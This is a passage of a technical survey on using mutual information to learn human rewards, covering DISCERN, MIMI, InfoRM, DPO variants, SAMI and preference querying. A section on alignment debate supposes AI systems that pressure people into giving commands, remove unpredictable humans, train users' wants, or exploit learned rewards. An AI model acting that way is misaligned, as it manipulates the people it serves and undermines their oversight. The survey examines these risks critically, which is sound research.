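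Suppose a robot has to put a cup on one of four equally likely shelves. If it drops the cup in the same place every time, q can do no better than give each shelf a probability of 1/4, and the average reward is log₂(1/4), or −2 bits. If the final image always identifies the goal, the average is 0. The improvement of 2 bits is the mutual information.

But the robot could also earn a perfect score of 0 by consistently using the wrong shelves. If it put the cup on shelf 2 when the goal was shelf 1, on shelf 3 when the goal was shelf 2, and so on, a flexible classifier would learn the rule and identify every goal correctly. The same problem arises, with two options instead of four, when a user smiles to show disapproval.

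DISCERN excludes such solutions through the design of q, which passes the goal image and the final image through the same network and measures how similar the results are. No other image can therefore score higher than an exact match. Warde-Farley and colleagues also relabel some attempts as if the goal had been a state that the machine reached near the end, and give those attempts a full reward. The direction again comes from outside the information objective, but it is easy to supply here because a goal and a result are both images of the same world, unlike a smile and a satisfied user.

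In practice, they also changed the reward to the similarity itself, with negative values set to zero. This reward lies between 0 and 1, and it is less noisy than log q because it doesn't depend on which other goals the classifier was given as options.

DISCERN learns what it means to reach a goal, but not which goals people have. Training a similar predictor on people requires examples of human behaviour paired with the true goals. Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) take this approach in *Supervised Reward Inference*, using rewards instead of goals. Each training task has a set of behaviour trajectories and a separate set of states labelled with their rewards. One network summarises the trajectories, and a second uses the summary to predict the reward in a given state. They train both networks by ordinary regression.

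With squared error and unlimited data, the prediction is the expected reward of a state given the behaviour, E[R(s) | behaviour], which has the same form as the ideal decoder of Xie and colleagues, E[R | Y = y]. IGL needs assumptions about random actions and conditional independence because it has no access to R. Labels remove the need for those assumptions and for a model of the demonstrator. For example, a person might point at a box instead of moving it. An IRL method that treats the gesture as an attempt to earn reward will infer that the person wants to hold their arm out. Supervised Reward Inference can learn that pointing at a box means wanting the box, if the training data contain enough examples of pointing. It could also learn from people who always did the opposite of what they wanted.

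Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, for any fixed kind of behaviour, the method approaches the best possible inference as the data grow. In their experiments, the method came close to the maximum score on an existing benchmark of suboptimal behaviour. On simulated robot tasks, it inferred rewards about as accurately as the demonstrations allowed.

"Fixed kind of behaviour" is an important restriction, because it requires the people who use the system to behave like the people in the training data. The easiest way to obtain labelled rewards is to assign people tasks, but someone carrying out an assigned task for an experimenter may behave differently from someone pursuing their own ends at home. IRL, by contrast, needs no labelled rewards, but a wrong model of behaviour can ruin the inference, as it did for Giles and Chan.

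### Learning from commands

A command gives a machine direct evidence of what someone wants only if the machine can interpret it. *First Contact* (Reddy, Levine and Dragan, 2022) considers an interface that has to translate raw signals, such as eye movements or hand gestures, into actions. The interface is not told what the signals mean, what the user is trying to do, or whether its actions succeeded.

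Write U for the user's command, S for the current state and S′ for the state that follows. Their objective adds two amounts of information. The first, I(S;U), is high when the user gives varied commands but responds consistently to each situation. Reddy and colleagues assume that an intuitive interface has this effect, because confused users press things at random. The second, I(U;S′ | S), is high when the command influences what happens next. The chain rule combines them:

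I(S;U) + I(U;S′ | S) = [H(U) − H(U | S)] + [H(U | S) − H(U | S,S′)] = I(U; S,S′)

The sum is the information between the command and the state transition. The method, MIMI, tries different interfaces on the user and searches for the one that maximises this information.

Reddy and colleagues motivate the first term with a keyboard whose keys someone has scrambled. Each key still produces a letter, so the second term alone cannot tell the scrambled keyboard from a normal one. But H(U | S), the measure of the user's confusion, appears in both terms with opposite signs and cancels. In a small case the cancellation is complete. Suppose the screen asks for one of four letters, all equally likely:

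| User and keyboard | I(S;U) | I(U;S′ given S) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled user, normal keys | 2 bits | 0 | 2 bits |
| Confused user pressing at random, scrambled keys | 0 | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Confused user pressing at random, dead keys | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The objective gives a low score to a keyboard whose output doesn't depend on the user's input. A confusing keyboard scores lower only if the effect of a command is noisy or partly hidden. If each key produces a random wrong letter 10% of the time, the score stays at 2 bits for the skilled user, because the request on the screen reveals the command, but drops to 1.37 bits for the confused user. Eye-tracking systems and robot arms are probably closer to this noisy case than to a noiseless keyboard, which may be why the method works better in practice than the noiseless example suggests.

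### How well the score tracks success

Reddy and colleagues first tested the score on existing data, 540,000 time steps of people using various interfaces. The data covered five domains: typing by eye gaze, two tasks with a simulated robot arm, and two versions of Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft. They compared the score of each user and interface with the true task reward. The average rank correlation was 0.43, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. The score predicted the reward in four of the five domains, and in each domain the interface with the highest score also had the highest reward.

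One version of Lunar Lander initially gave a strong negative correlation because an automated assistant was preventing crashes by overruling many of the player's commands. This reduced the player's influence over the next state but increased it over the rest of the game, since a player who has crashed has no influence. Reddy and colleagues replaced the next state in the objective with the final state of the game, and the correlation became positive. They also used the final state in one of the robot tasks.

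They acknowledge that choosing the time span requires knowing how far ahead the user is looking when giving commands. This is a bigger difficulty than it may sound. They discovered the problem by checking the score against the true reward, and a designer without access to that reward would have seen a plausible score and picked the worse interface.

In a live study, 12 participants steered a cursor with a mouse whose direction the interface rotated by an unknown angle. MIMI tried up to 30 angles per person, with ten short attempts at each. In under 30 minutes of training, it found angles that let users reach the target much faster than random rotations did. The rank correlation between score and performance was 0.87.

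The settings it found had almost no rotation for some users and a rotation of about 180 degrees for others, which made the cursor move in the opposite direction from the mouse. People can learn to invert a direction fairly easily, so both settings allowed consistent control. The score doesn't show which setting the user would call normal. Reversal did little harm here because the users could see the cursor and adapt. In IGL, however, the person giving the feedback may never find out that the machine has interpreted it as its opposite.

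It is less obvious why the other angles scored lower. Any fixed rotation leaves the command recoverable from the cursor's movement, so the exact mutual information should be about the same for all angles. One possible reason is that users with an awkward rotation often got stuck at the edge of the screen, where pushing further has no effect. Another is that Reddy and colleagues trained the critic for only 1,000 small steps on a few attempts, so it may have detected only simple patterns, which skilled users are more likely to produce.

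In the last, harder test, one of the researchers played Lunar Lander using hand gestures in front of a webcam. The interface had eight adjustable parameters, the most in any of the experiments. After 200 games, it let the player avoid most crashes and occasionally land.

MIMI gives an interface a single score based on a period of use. It does not rate individual states or actions, so it cannot label rounds in a log as a reward decoder does, and its score cannot be used to tell a new machine what the user wants. MIMI makes it possible to choose between interfaces without making the user's goals explicit.

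### The case for such objectives, and the objection

Some people interested in AI safety see that last property as an advantage. One participant in an online discussion of alignment described *First Contact* as one of the most promising papers on corrigibility, the quality of accepting human correction. A system rewarded only for passing on a person's commands depends on that person, so it should stop when the commands stop, and it has no separate goal to defend against its user. The same participant warned that a much more capable system might pressure people into giving it instructions.

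A second participant objected that a command's information can reach the world without its meaning. Suppose a screen lets the user choose whether a lamp should be on or off, and the user chooses "on". The machine places a coin heads up, and would have placed it tails up for "off". The user's one bit has reached the world, but the lamp hasn't changed. Someone replied in the same discussion that this overlooks the first term, I(S;U), which is meant to make the mapping intuitive. That is the term's purpose, but the sum doesn't achieve it in this case. The coin records the command perfectly, so I(U; S,S′) is 1 bit, just as it would be for a working lamp, even if the frustrated user starts choosing at random.

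Another objection was raised against a related proposal, to align a machine by having it maximise the mutual information between the present state of the world and the next. This quantity is high when the present determines the future. People are among the least predictable things in the world, so a powerful optimiser would have a reason to restrict or remove them. The proposer replied that the objective also rewards variety in the states that follow. But the machine could produce that variety without people, for instance by building elaborate clockwork.

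*First Contact* is less exposed to this objection because a user who always gives the same command adds nothing to its score. The score instead favours users whose every command has a distinct and immediate effect. An interface could achieve this by serving people better, or by training them to want only things that it can register clearly. The interfaces that Reddy and colleagues built had little scope to train people in this way, since they had at most eight parameters and half an hour of contact. An assistant that talks to someone every day would have much more.

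## How does mutual information enter learning from comparisons?

The standard way to learn a reward from people's choices already maximises a lower bound on mutual information. Newer methods add explicit information terms, some to the reward model and others to the training of a language model that has no separate reward model. Researchers also use mutual information to decide which comparison to ask for next. Most of this work assumes that people usually choose the option they like better, which determines the direction of the reward in a way that the smiles and frowns in interaction-grounded learning could not.

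### The Bradley–Terry model as an information bound

Show someone a prompt x and two responses, a₁ and a₂, and ask which is better. Under the Bradley–Terry model, they choose a₁ with probability

σ(r(x,a₁) − r(x,a₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

This is noisily rational choice with two options and κ absorbed into the reward, so a reward gap of ln 9, about 2.2, again means that people pick the better response 90% of the time. The probabilities depend only on the gap, so adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves them unchanged.

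Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of training chat assistants, fits r with a neural network and then trains the assistant to produce responses with a high reward. The fit minimises the average of

−log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected))

which is the log loss of a classifier that predicts people's choices.

To see the connection with information, let Y be the position of the response the person picks. If the two responses appear in random order, Y is equally likely to be first or second, so its entropy is log 2, or 0.693 nats. The Barber–Agakov bound then gives

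I(Y; X,A₁,A₂) ≥ log 2 − (the reward model's expected loss)

If a reward model has a loss of 0.55 nats on held-out comparisons, a choice therefore carries at least 0.14 nats, or 0.21 bits, of information about the prompt and the pair, sampling error aside. A model that gives every response the same reward has a loss of log 2, which gives a lower bound of zero. The comparisons have to be held out because memorised ones would inflate the bound.

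So ordinary reward modelling is already a variational information method. It avoids the min-max problem of VI-IGL because it only maximises information, and uses only a lower bound to do so.

When the estimate is low, we can't tell why from the loss alone. If people pick the better response only 76% of the time, no reward model can get its loss below about 0.55 nats, so a loss of 0.55 could come from a perfect model of inconsistent people or a mediocre model of consistent ones.

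The Bradley–Terry model can also miss information. *Beyond RLHF* (2025) treats the model as an explicit assumption about how preferences reveal an ideal language model, and notes that it rules out cyclic preferences. Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each with 90% reliability. Each choice carries 0.53 bits about the pair, but the best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three responses the same reward, so the lower bound it gives on the information is zero. A classifier that takes both responses as input could detect the cycle, but it would not give each response its own reward.

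The same argument works for more than two options. If someone picks the best of K responses shown in random order, and the model predicts the choice with probabilities proportional to exp(r), then log K minus the loss is a lower bound on the information in the choice. This bound has the form of InfoNCE, with the reward function as the critic. Suppose one of four responses has a reward 2.2 higher than each of the other three. A noisily rational person picks it 75% of the time, and the choice carries 0.79 bits. A comparison of two responses drawn at random from the four carries 0.27 bits on average, because half of these pairs leave out the best one.

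### Compressing what the reward model sees

A reward model can lower its training loss by relying on features that have little to do with quality, such as length. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, try to prevent this by restricting how much the model can store about each response. A language model converts the response into the mean and variance of a Gaussian distribution, training draws a noisy vector from that distribution, and a small network turns the vector into a reward. Writing T for the vectors of both responses in a pair, the objective is to maximise

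I(T; Y) − γ × I(X,A₁,A₂; T | Y)

where γ sets the strength of the compression. The term being subtracted is the information that T keeps about the prompt and responses beyond what the choice itself reveals. T depends on the choice only through the prompt and responses, so the chain rule turns the objective into

(1 + γ) × I(T; Y) − γ × I(X,A₁,A₂; T)

which is the information bottleneck with the choice as the relevant variable.

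Miao and colleagues estimate I(T; Y) with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss and the compression term with the KL divergence between each response's Gaussian and a fixed standard one. This divergence is zero when the two Gaussians match, and moving the mean by one standard deviation in one dimension adds half a nat, so a feature has to improve the predictions enough to outweigh the penalty it adds. The estimate of I(T; Y) is a lower bound and the estimate of the compression term is an upper bound. Both errors make a reward model look worse than it is, so InfoRM avoids the problem that a weak critic G causes in VI-IGL.

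The bottleneck can only remove features that don't help predict choices. If people in the data chose longer answers more often, length helps predict their choices, so the objective rewards keeping it. Miao and colleagues want to remove features that correlate with the labels but are irrelevant to actual preferences. The labels are the objective's only source of information about actual preferences, so it can filter out chance correlations in a finite sample but not a consistent bias in how people choose.

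InfoRM learns a reward, and a separate stage of reinforcement learning then trains the assistant. In a simulation, a 7-billion-parameter reward model stood in for the human and labelled comparisons for reward models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. With a standard reward model, training eventually raised the learned reward while the score from the simulated human fell. With InfoRM, both kept rising, even when 25% of the labels were wrong. In a test on real comparisons, GPT-4 judged that an assistant trained with InfoRM beat one trained with a standard reward model on helpfulness in 54.5% of cases and lost in 12.0%.

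The stronger baseline adds a KL penalty, which discourages the assistant from moving far from its original behaviour. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) repeats this comparison with four language models. The table shows the percentage of comparisons that InfoRM won, tied and lost.

| Language model | Helpfulness (win / tie / lose) | Harmlessness (win / tie / lose) |
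|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 64.4 / 25.7 / 9.9 | 34.9 / 36.7 / 28.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 70.5 / 20.4 / 9.1 | 37.6 / 29.5 / 32.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.1 / 23.2 / 14.7 | 29.7 / 32.5 / 37.8 |
| Llama3-8B | 63.1 / 24.8 / 12.1 | 25.1 / 47.6 / 27.3 |

InfoRM has a large advantage on helpfulness with all four models. On harmlessness, it loses more often than it wins with two of them, although the paper's captions describe its performance as consistently superior. The paper also introduces a penalty, meant to catch over-optimisation, for responses whose vectors lie far from those of the original model. With this penalty, Qwen2.5-7B wins 33.9% of the harmlessness comparisons and loses 27.1%.

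### Training the policy without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without a separate reward model by expressing the reward through the assistant's own probabilities:

r(x,a) = λ × log(π(a | x) / π_ref(a | x))

Here π is the assistant being trained, π_ref is a frozen copy of it from before training, and λ is a scaling factor. Substituting this reward into the Bradley–Terry loss gives a loss that trains the assistant directly. The information bound still holds, because DPO is a Bradley–Terry model with a particular kind of reward function.

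*InfoPO* (Xiao, Ge and colleagues, 2025) interprets DPO differently, as an InfoNCE estimate of I(A; L | X), where A is a single response and L is a label that says whether people preferred it. This doesn't quite work, because InfoNCE compares a real pair with randomly shuffled ones, and the rejected response in a comparison isn't a random draw.

To see the difference, suppose that responses vary evenly in quality from worst to best and that people always pick the better of two. The DPO loss can then approach zero, so log 2 minus the loss approaches 1 bit. But a single response carries only 0.28 bits about whether it won, since a middling response wins about half the time. Log 2 minus the loss is therefore not a lower bound on I(A; L | X), though it is a valid one on the information about the whole pair. (Xiao and colleagues leave out the log 2, which makes their expression negative and the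 bound true but empty.)

Their own method, InfoPO, replaces InfoNCE with the NWJ bound. It trains the policy directly by minimising the average of

−log π(preferred | x) + π(rejected | x) / π_ref(rejected | x)

InfoPO is meant to fix a known problem with DPO, whose loss can fall even when the preferred response becomes less likely, because it depends only on the gap between the two responses. If training makes the preferred response 100 times less likely and the rejected one 1,000 times less likely, the DPO loss at λ = 1 falls from 0.69 to 0.10, while the InfoPO loss rises by 3.6. The second term of the InfoPO loss starts at 1 and can't go below 0, so the loss can't fall below its starting value if the average log probability of the preferred responses has dropped by more than 1 nat.

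That property is useful, but the information argument explains less of it than the paper suggests. The NWJ bound requires the comparison responses to be random draws from π_ref. With such draws, the second term would average exactly 1 for every policy, and training would just copy the preferred responses. InfoPO does more than copy only because it uses rejected responses, which lost their comparisons, instead of random draws. For example, suppose half of π_ref's responses are good, half are bad, and a good one beats a bad one 90% of the time. A policy that copies the preferred responses gives a good response 70% of the time. The policy that minimises InfoPO's loss does so 82% of the time, and the one that minimises DPO's loss at λ = 1 does so 90% of the time.

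Xiao and colleagues tested InfoPO with Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B on seven benchmarks and reported consistent improvements over earlier methods, particularly in reasoning. The probability of the preferred responses also fell less during training with InfoPO than with DPO, as expected from its loss.

*Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* (Liao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) presents RMiPO, a method that instead uses information between the prompt and the response. It measures log(π(a | x) / π(a)), which is near zero for a stock phrase like "That's a great question" because the phrase is about equally likely after any prompt. RMiPO trains the policy to separate the preferred response from the rejected one by a margin, which shrinks when the preferred response is already more specific to the prompt. People's choices still determine which response is better. Liao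 and colleagues report better results than earlier methods, with 15–20% less training overhead.

### Written principles in place of labels

*Self-Supervised Alignment with Mutual Information* (Fränken, Zelikman and colleagues, 2024) uses no preference labels. Its method, SAMI, maximises I(A; M | X), where M is a short list of written principles, such as being helpful and harmless. InfoGAIL similarly rewards a policy for making its hidden code easy to guess, but in SAMI the code is an English text that the model already partly understands.

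1. A language model writes a set of principles and their opposites, and SAMI combines these into several different lists.
2. For each user query, the model being trained writes one response under each list.
3. The same model calculates how probable each response is under every list, which gives a square grid of probabilities.
4. Training raises the probability of each response under its own list, compared with the other lists and with the other responses.

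Step 4 is InfoNCE. The best critic for this problem is the log probability of the response given the query and the principles, which a language model can compute exactly, so SAMI needs no separate critic. It trains the policy directly, without learning a reward.

Maximising mutual information alone can't make the model obey the principles, because a model that was rude when asked to be polite and polite when asked to be rude would score as well as an obedient one. Fränken and colleagues assume that the pretrained model already has a weak tendency to follow the principles, and SAMI strengthens whatever connection already exists between principles and responses. The model could also strengthen this connection in useless ways, for example by putting a distinctive word in every response to identify the list of principles it was given. They warn that too much optimisation can produce gibberish,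 and they take only a few training steps in the early rounds to guard against this.

After three rounds of training, Mistral-7B beat its original version 66% of the time on helpful queries and 77% on harmless ones, with GPT-4 judging which response followed the principles better. It also beat a version given ordinary instruction training, 54% and 57% of the time respectively. With 250 queries in each test, the standard error is about three percentage points, so the 54% is weak evidence of an advantage. In summarisation, principles written by a small model helped a larger one beat its original version 65% of the time. A 70-billion-parameter model reached win rates of up to 68% on principles it had trained with and 67% on new ones.

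In one example, the original model answers a question about how to pick a lock with instructions, while the trained model recommends a locksmith and adds that picking locks is illegal in most jurisdictions. The method can teach this kind of caution, but its objective doesn't check whether the legal claim is true.

*An Exploration of Self-Supervised Mutual Information Alignment for Multi-Task Settings* (2024) later compared SAMI with DPO and plain supervised training, using Llama-3.1-8B trained on responses from the model's instruction-tuned version. GPT-4 again judged how well the responses followed principles, and SAMI won 57.5% of the time against DPO and 58.2% against supervised training.

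MI-EPO, published in July 2026, combines the information in SAMI with preference feedback. Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information*, train a single assistant that accepts a list of weights, such as 70% helpfulness and 30% harmlessness, and adjusts its responses to match. With M now standing for the weights, w_k for the weight on objective k and Y_k for the feedback on it, they split the total information into

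I(A; M | X) + the weighted sum over k of w_k × I(A; Y_k | X,M)

In each round, the assistant writes two responses under one set of weights, and existing reward models determine which is better on each objective. Training uses DPO for the feedback terms. For the mutual information term, I(A; M | X), it lowers the probability of the same responses under a different set of weights, which makes responses more distinctive of the weights that produced them. An assistant that became more harmless whenever the user asked for helpfulness would score well on this term, but the feedback terms would penalise it, a correction that SAMI lacks.

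MI-EPO trains the policy directly. Without the I(A; M | X) term, it is the same as an earlier method, MO-ODPO, so comparing the two isolates the term's effect. Each table cell gives the score without the term, then with it.

| Task | Coverage of trade-offs | Match to weights | Spread for fixed weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful and harmless, Alpaca-7B | 1.54 → 2.70 | 0.82 → 1.01 | 0.62 → 0.29 |
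| Helpful and harmless, Qwen3-8B | 1.68 → 1.98 | 0.64 → 0.68 | 0.57 → 0.52 |
| Helpful, harmless and humorous, Qwen3-8B | 3.12 → 5.84 | 0.27 → 0.35 | 0.47 → 0.44 |

Higher is better for coverage and match, and lower is better for spread. MI-EPO improves on all three measures in every task, though only slightly for Qwen3-8B with two objectives. Reward models produced both the training feedback and the scores, so the results show that the weights control what the reward models measure, but not whether people would notice the same differences.

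### Choosing which question to ask

All the methods so far learn from whatever comparisons they are given. But comparisons take people's time, and Bıyık (2022) points out in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* that each one carries little information. A demonstration shows what someone does at every step, while a choice between two options carries at most one bit. The learner can partly make up for this by choosing its questions well.

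It starts with a probability distribution over the parameters w of the reward function and updates it by Bayes' rule after each answer. For every possible question, it calculates how much the answer would be expected to reveal about w:

I(answer; w) = H(answer) − H(answer | w)

and then asks the question with the highest value. H(answer) is the learner's uncertainty about what the person will say. H(answer | w) is the uncertainty that would remain if the learner knew the reward function, because people don't answer perfectly reliably.

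With two equally likely hypotheses about the reward, the possibilities are easy to compare:

| Question | H(answer) | H(answer given w) | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hypotheses predict opposite answers, each 90% reliable | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |
| Both hypotheses predict a random answer | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| Both hypotheses predict the same answer, 90% reliable | 0.47 bits | 0.47 bits | 0 |

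A learner that chose questions only by how uncertain it was of the answer would rate the first two equally. Subtracting H(answer | w) rules out the one where the person would be guessing. This is the idea behind *Asking Easy Questions* (2019), which notes that hard questions frustrate people and that every question takes time and effort. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) uses the same measure, but its learner starts by learning what it can from demonstrations. It contrasts information gain with volume removal, an older approach that tries to eliminate as many hypotheses as possible but sometimes chooses uninformative questions.

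Even if a learner could always find a question that split 1,000 equally likely reward functions evenly, it would need about 19 questions, at 0.53 bits each, to pick out the right one reliably.

### Does every parameter matter?

In *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (2024), Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues argue that learning all the parameters of a reward function isn't the goal, because many different parameter values can lead to the same behaviour. A learner that maximises information about the parameters may therefore waste questions on differences that don't affect behaviour.

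Suppose a robot is learning how someone likes to be handed a cup. The person may prefer a fast or slow handover and a red or blue cup, and the robot considers all four combinations equally likely. The person answers questions about colour correctly 95% of the time and questions about speed correctly 90% of the time. A colour question therefore yields 0.71 bits of information and a speed question 0.53, so a robot that maximises mutual information asks about colour, even if every cup in the house is red and the answer is useless.

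In their alternative, the designer supplies a function f that measures how well two reward functions agree on whatever matters, such as how they rank the behaviours the robot will actually choose between. For each possible answer to a question, the learner works out what its beliefs would become and computes the average agreement between two reward functions drawn from them. It then asks the question with the highest expected agreement. If f is 1 when two reward functions agree about speed and 0 otherwise, the speed question scores 0.82 and the colour question 0.50, so the robot now asks about speed. Information gain is a special case in which f is the logarithm of the updated probability of the parameters.

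Ellis and colleagues tested this on an artificial problem, on a simulated feeding robot, and on judging the quality of online comments. In each test, the method learned a reward from comparisons in one domain and applied it in another. For the robot, the domains were two different models of arm. Simulated people made the comparisons, picking the better option about 95% of the time. The new method beat information gain on every measure of agreement tested, by up to 85%.

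The comparison favours the new method in one respect, because its versions of f could use examples from the new domain, while the information-gain learner had no knowledge of that domain. Some of the advantage may come from this knowledge rather than from replacing mutual information. In the cup example, a learner that maximised information about the preferred speed, instead of about all the parameters, would also ask the right question, because the speed question carries 0.53 bits about speed and the colour question carries none. Ellis and colleagues cite earlier work that takes a similar approach, maximising information about the differences between plausibly optimal policies. So the objection is mainly to the choice of variable, and a designer who can say which behaviour matters could build that into either method.

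### When the learner can't predict what it is offering

Information gain also assumes that the learner knows what the options are. With a powered exoskeleton, it may know only the control settings, and not how they affect a particular person's effort or fatigue until that person tries them. *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (Park and Collins, September 2026) proposes learning a forward model, which predicts the outcomes of each setting, together with an inverse model, which learns from comparisons how much the person values those outcomes.

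In Boundary Lookahead, Park and Collins choose a set of settings that the person's preferences don't yet clearly separate from the current one. For each setting they might try next, they estimate how the result would update the forward model and the reward model, and how much this would reduce the mutual information still available from comparisons across the whole set. They try the setting with the largest expected reduction. A trial can therefore be worthwhile because it improves the forward model, even if the comparison gives little information about the reward. A simpler method would predict the outcome of every setting and try the one whose comparison with the previous setting should be most informative about the reward. But if the forward model is wrong, the person experiences a different outcome from the one predicted, and the comparison may reveal little.

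In simulations with 30 users, predicting preferences with 10% error took 958 comparisons with random questions, 563 with information gain and 413 with Boundary Lookahead. At two minutes per trial, Boundary Lookahead takes five hours less than information gain, but it still takes almost 14 hours, which is a long time for someone wearing an exoskeleton. About 50 comparisons were enough when the test excluded close comparisons.

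Information gain did worse as the number of outcomes grew, and with the most outcomes tested it needed more comparisons than random questioning. Park and Collins suggest that it concentrates questions in regions where the learner has little data and the hypotheses disagree only because they extrapolate differently. The cup example has a different problem, but in both cases the learner uses questions to resolve disagreements when resolving them doesn't help much elsewhere.

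Better predictions of preferences didn't always lead to better settings. When the learner could choose from the full range of settings, Boundary Lookahead and information gain came about equally close to the best one. Boundary Lookahead did better when Park and Collins restricted the range afterwards in 210 different ways, as a new device or safety rule might. They also found that leaving out an outcome the user cared about did far more damage than including an irrelevant one. The method has so far been tested only on simulated users, and real people may answer less consistently.

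## Does a decoder that carries the most information capture what people value?

Maximising mutual information is not enough to capture what people value. Mutual information measures how closely a decoded reward follows people's reactions. A decoder can score well while ranking outcomes in the wrong order, mistaking a habit for a preference, or rewarding the machine for misleading people. Preventing these errors requires knowledge that the objective does not contain. Even a decoder that is accurate on its own logged data can fail later, because a policy trained on its rewards changes which reactions the decoder has to interpret.

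### Order and scale

With a binary reward, the only ambiguity the objective leaves is which label means success. The ambiguity grows quickly with more outcomes. Suppose a user can be pleased, indifferent or annoyed, and a decoder sorts reactions into these three groups perfectly. Mutual information depends on how often the groups occur, not on which reward each one gets, so all six ways of assigning the rewards 1, 0 and −1 score the same. Only one of the six ranks pleased above indifferent and indifferent above annoyed. With a ten-point scale, there are over 3.6 million possible assignments.

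Even a correct ranking of outcomes may not determine which policy is better. Suppose a cautious assistant always leaves its user indifferent, while a bold one pleases the user 60% of the time and annoys them 40% of the time. Let pleasure be worth 1 and indifference 0. The bold assistant is better if annoyance is worth −1, because it averages 0.2, but worse if annoyance is worth −2, because it then averages −0.2, even though the ranking of the three outcomes is the same.

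A designer could avoid the question of scale by keeping the reward binary, since any two numbers in the right order rank policies the same way. But three outcomes then have to share two labels, and the information objective may group them badly. Suppose the question and the answer determine the outcome, and that 55% of logged rounds left the user indifferent, 20% pleased and 25% annoyed. Separating pleased users from the rest keeps 0.72 bits, separating annoyed users keeps 0.81, and separating indifferent users keeps 0.99. The most informative binary decoder therefore groups pleased and annoyed users together. VI-IGL's rule for choosing which label means success would then count either reaction as success, because reactions make up less than half of the log.

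We can infer the scale of a reward from people's choices if we know enough about how they choose. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) shows that noisily rational comparisons reveal more about a reward than error-free ones do. If someone picks the better option 90% of the time in one pair and 60% of the time in another, the inferred reward gaps are 2.2 and 0.4. If they never made a mistake, their choices would reveal only the order of the rewards. The inference relies heavily on the mistakes having exactly the assumed exponential form.

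Choices between gambles are another source of evidence about what people value. If the user weighs outcomes by their probabilities and finds the bold and cautious assistants equally good, annoyance must be worth −1.5.

### Different rewards, same behaviour

Skalse and colleagues treat a source of data as a function from rewards to observations. If two rewards produce the same observations, no amount of data from that source can distinguish them. This is harmless if both rewards also lead to the same decision.

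Demonstrations by a noisily rational person leave two kinds of freedom, even when the learner knows exactly how noisy the person is. One is potential shaping, which changes the reward to

r′(s,a,s′) = r(s,a,s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s′ is the next state, γ is the discount factor and Φ is any function of the state. The added terms work like a refundable deposit. The person receives γΦ on entering a state and pays back Φ on leaving it one step later, when discounting makes the two amounts equal. No route gains an advantage over another from the same starting point, so behaviour stays the same.

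The other kind of freedom comes from chance. Suppose a vending machine gives coffee half the time and tea the other half. Someone who values coffee at 1 and tea at 0 will use it exactly as much as someone with the opposite tastes. If a new machine gives coffee 90% of the time, pressing the button is worth 0.9 to the coffee drinker and 0.1 to the tea drinker. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that wherever the new environment's transition probabilities differ from the old ones, a reward that fits the demonstrations can give an action any expected value. The result applies to rewards that depend on the next state, as they do here.

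Other kinds of data leave different ambiguities about the reward. Perfectly optimal demonstrations are consistent with any reward that makes the same actions best. Noisily rational comparisons between short pieces of behaviour determine the reward of every transition that can occur, so asking people which drink they prefer would resolve the vending-machine case. If the environment stays the same and the aim is only to find an optimal policy, most of these ambiguities don't matter. Error-free comparisons are an exception, because they leave cases like that of the bold and cautious assistants unresolved.

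Economists reached similar limits when inferring preferences from choices over time. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds people's beliefs as a second unknown, and notes that a known reward, such as 1 for a serving player who wins and 0 for one who doesn't, helps to identify those beliefs. Some predictions about new situations hold even when the data don't identify the reward exactly. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), the data identify a reward that depends only on the state, up to a constant, if and only if the environment's transitions rule out every non-constant shaping term that also depends only on the state.

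### Values or irrationality?

These results assume that the learner knows how a person turns a reward into behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They call the link between reward and behaviour a planner, and point out that any reward fits any behaviour if the planner is free to vary. Suppose someone checks their phone eighty times a day:

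| How the person chooses | What the person wants | What a helpful assistant would do |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the best option | To check the phone this often | Make checking easier |
| Gives in to impulses | To concentrate | Silence the phone |
| Takes the worst option | To leave the phone alone | Silence the phone |
| Follows a fixed habit | Nothing in particular | Nothing |

Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation, the usual way to choose between competing ones, doesn't help identify the true reward. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Given a program for the true planner and reward, a few more instructions apply the planner to the reward to produce the person's behaviour, and a few more turn that behaviour into a trivial explanation, such as "the person wants to do exactly what they do".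 The shortest program for the trivial explanation is therefore never much longer than the one for the true explanation. Reversing both the planner and the reward also takes only a few instructions, so the opposite of the true reward is about as simple as the true reward.

They also argue that the true explanation is probably longer than the trivial ones, because it has to include details of human bias, such as why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This claim is a conjecture, supported by examples.

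If we assume nothing about the planner, every policy a machine could follow risks at least half of the greatest possible regret. Observing the person in more environments may not help, because an unknown planner can explain the new behaviour too.

Calculating the mutual information between rewards and behaviour requires a planner. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, calculated it for simulated people whose biases they knew, and found that biased people often revealed more about their rewards than rational ones. One driving task had four possible preferences, so there were at most 2 bits to learn. A driver who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same whatever the preference and revealed 0.006 bits. A driver who planned only three steps ahead swerved off the road to overtake if speed mattered enough, and revealed 1.0 bits.

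But when Chan and colleagues' learner wrongly assumed noisy rationality, its conclusions could be worse than its guesses before it had observed anything.

### How much outside knowledge is enough?

Armstrong and Mindermann do not think the problem is hopeless. People often agree when they judge each other's aims and lapses, so they must share assumptions that they did not get from observation alone. A machine might need only some of these assumptions.

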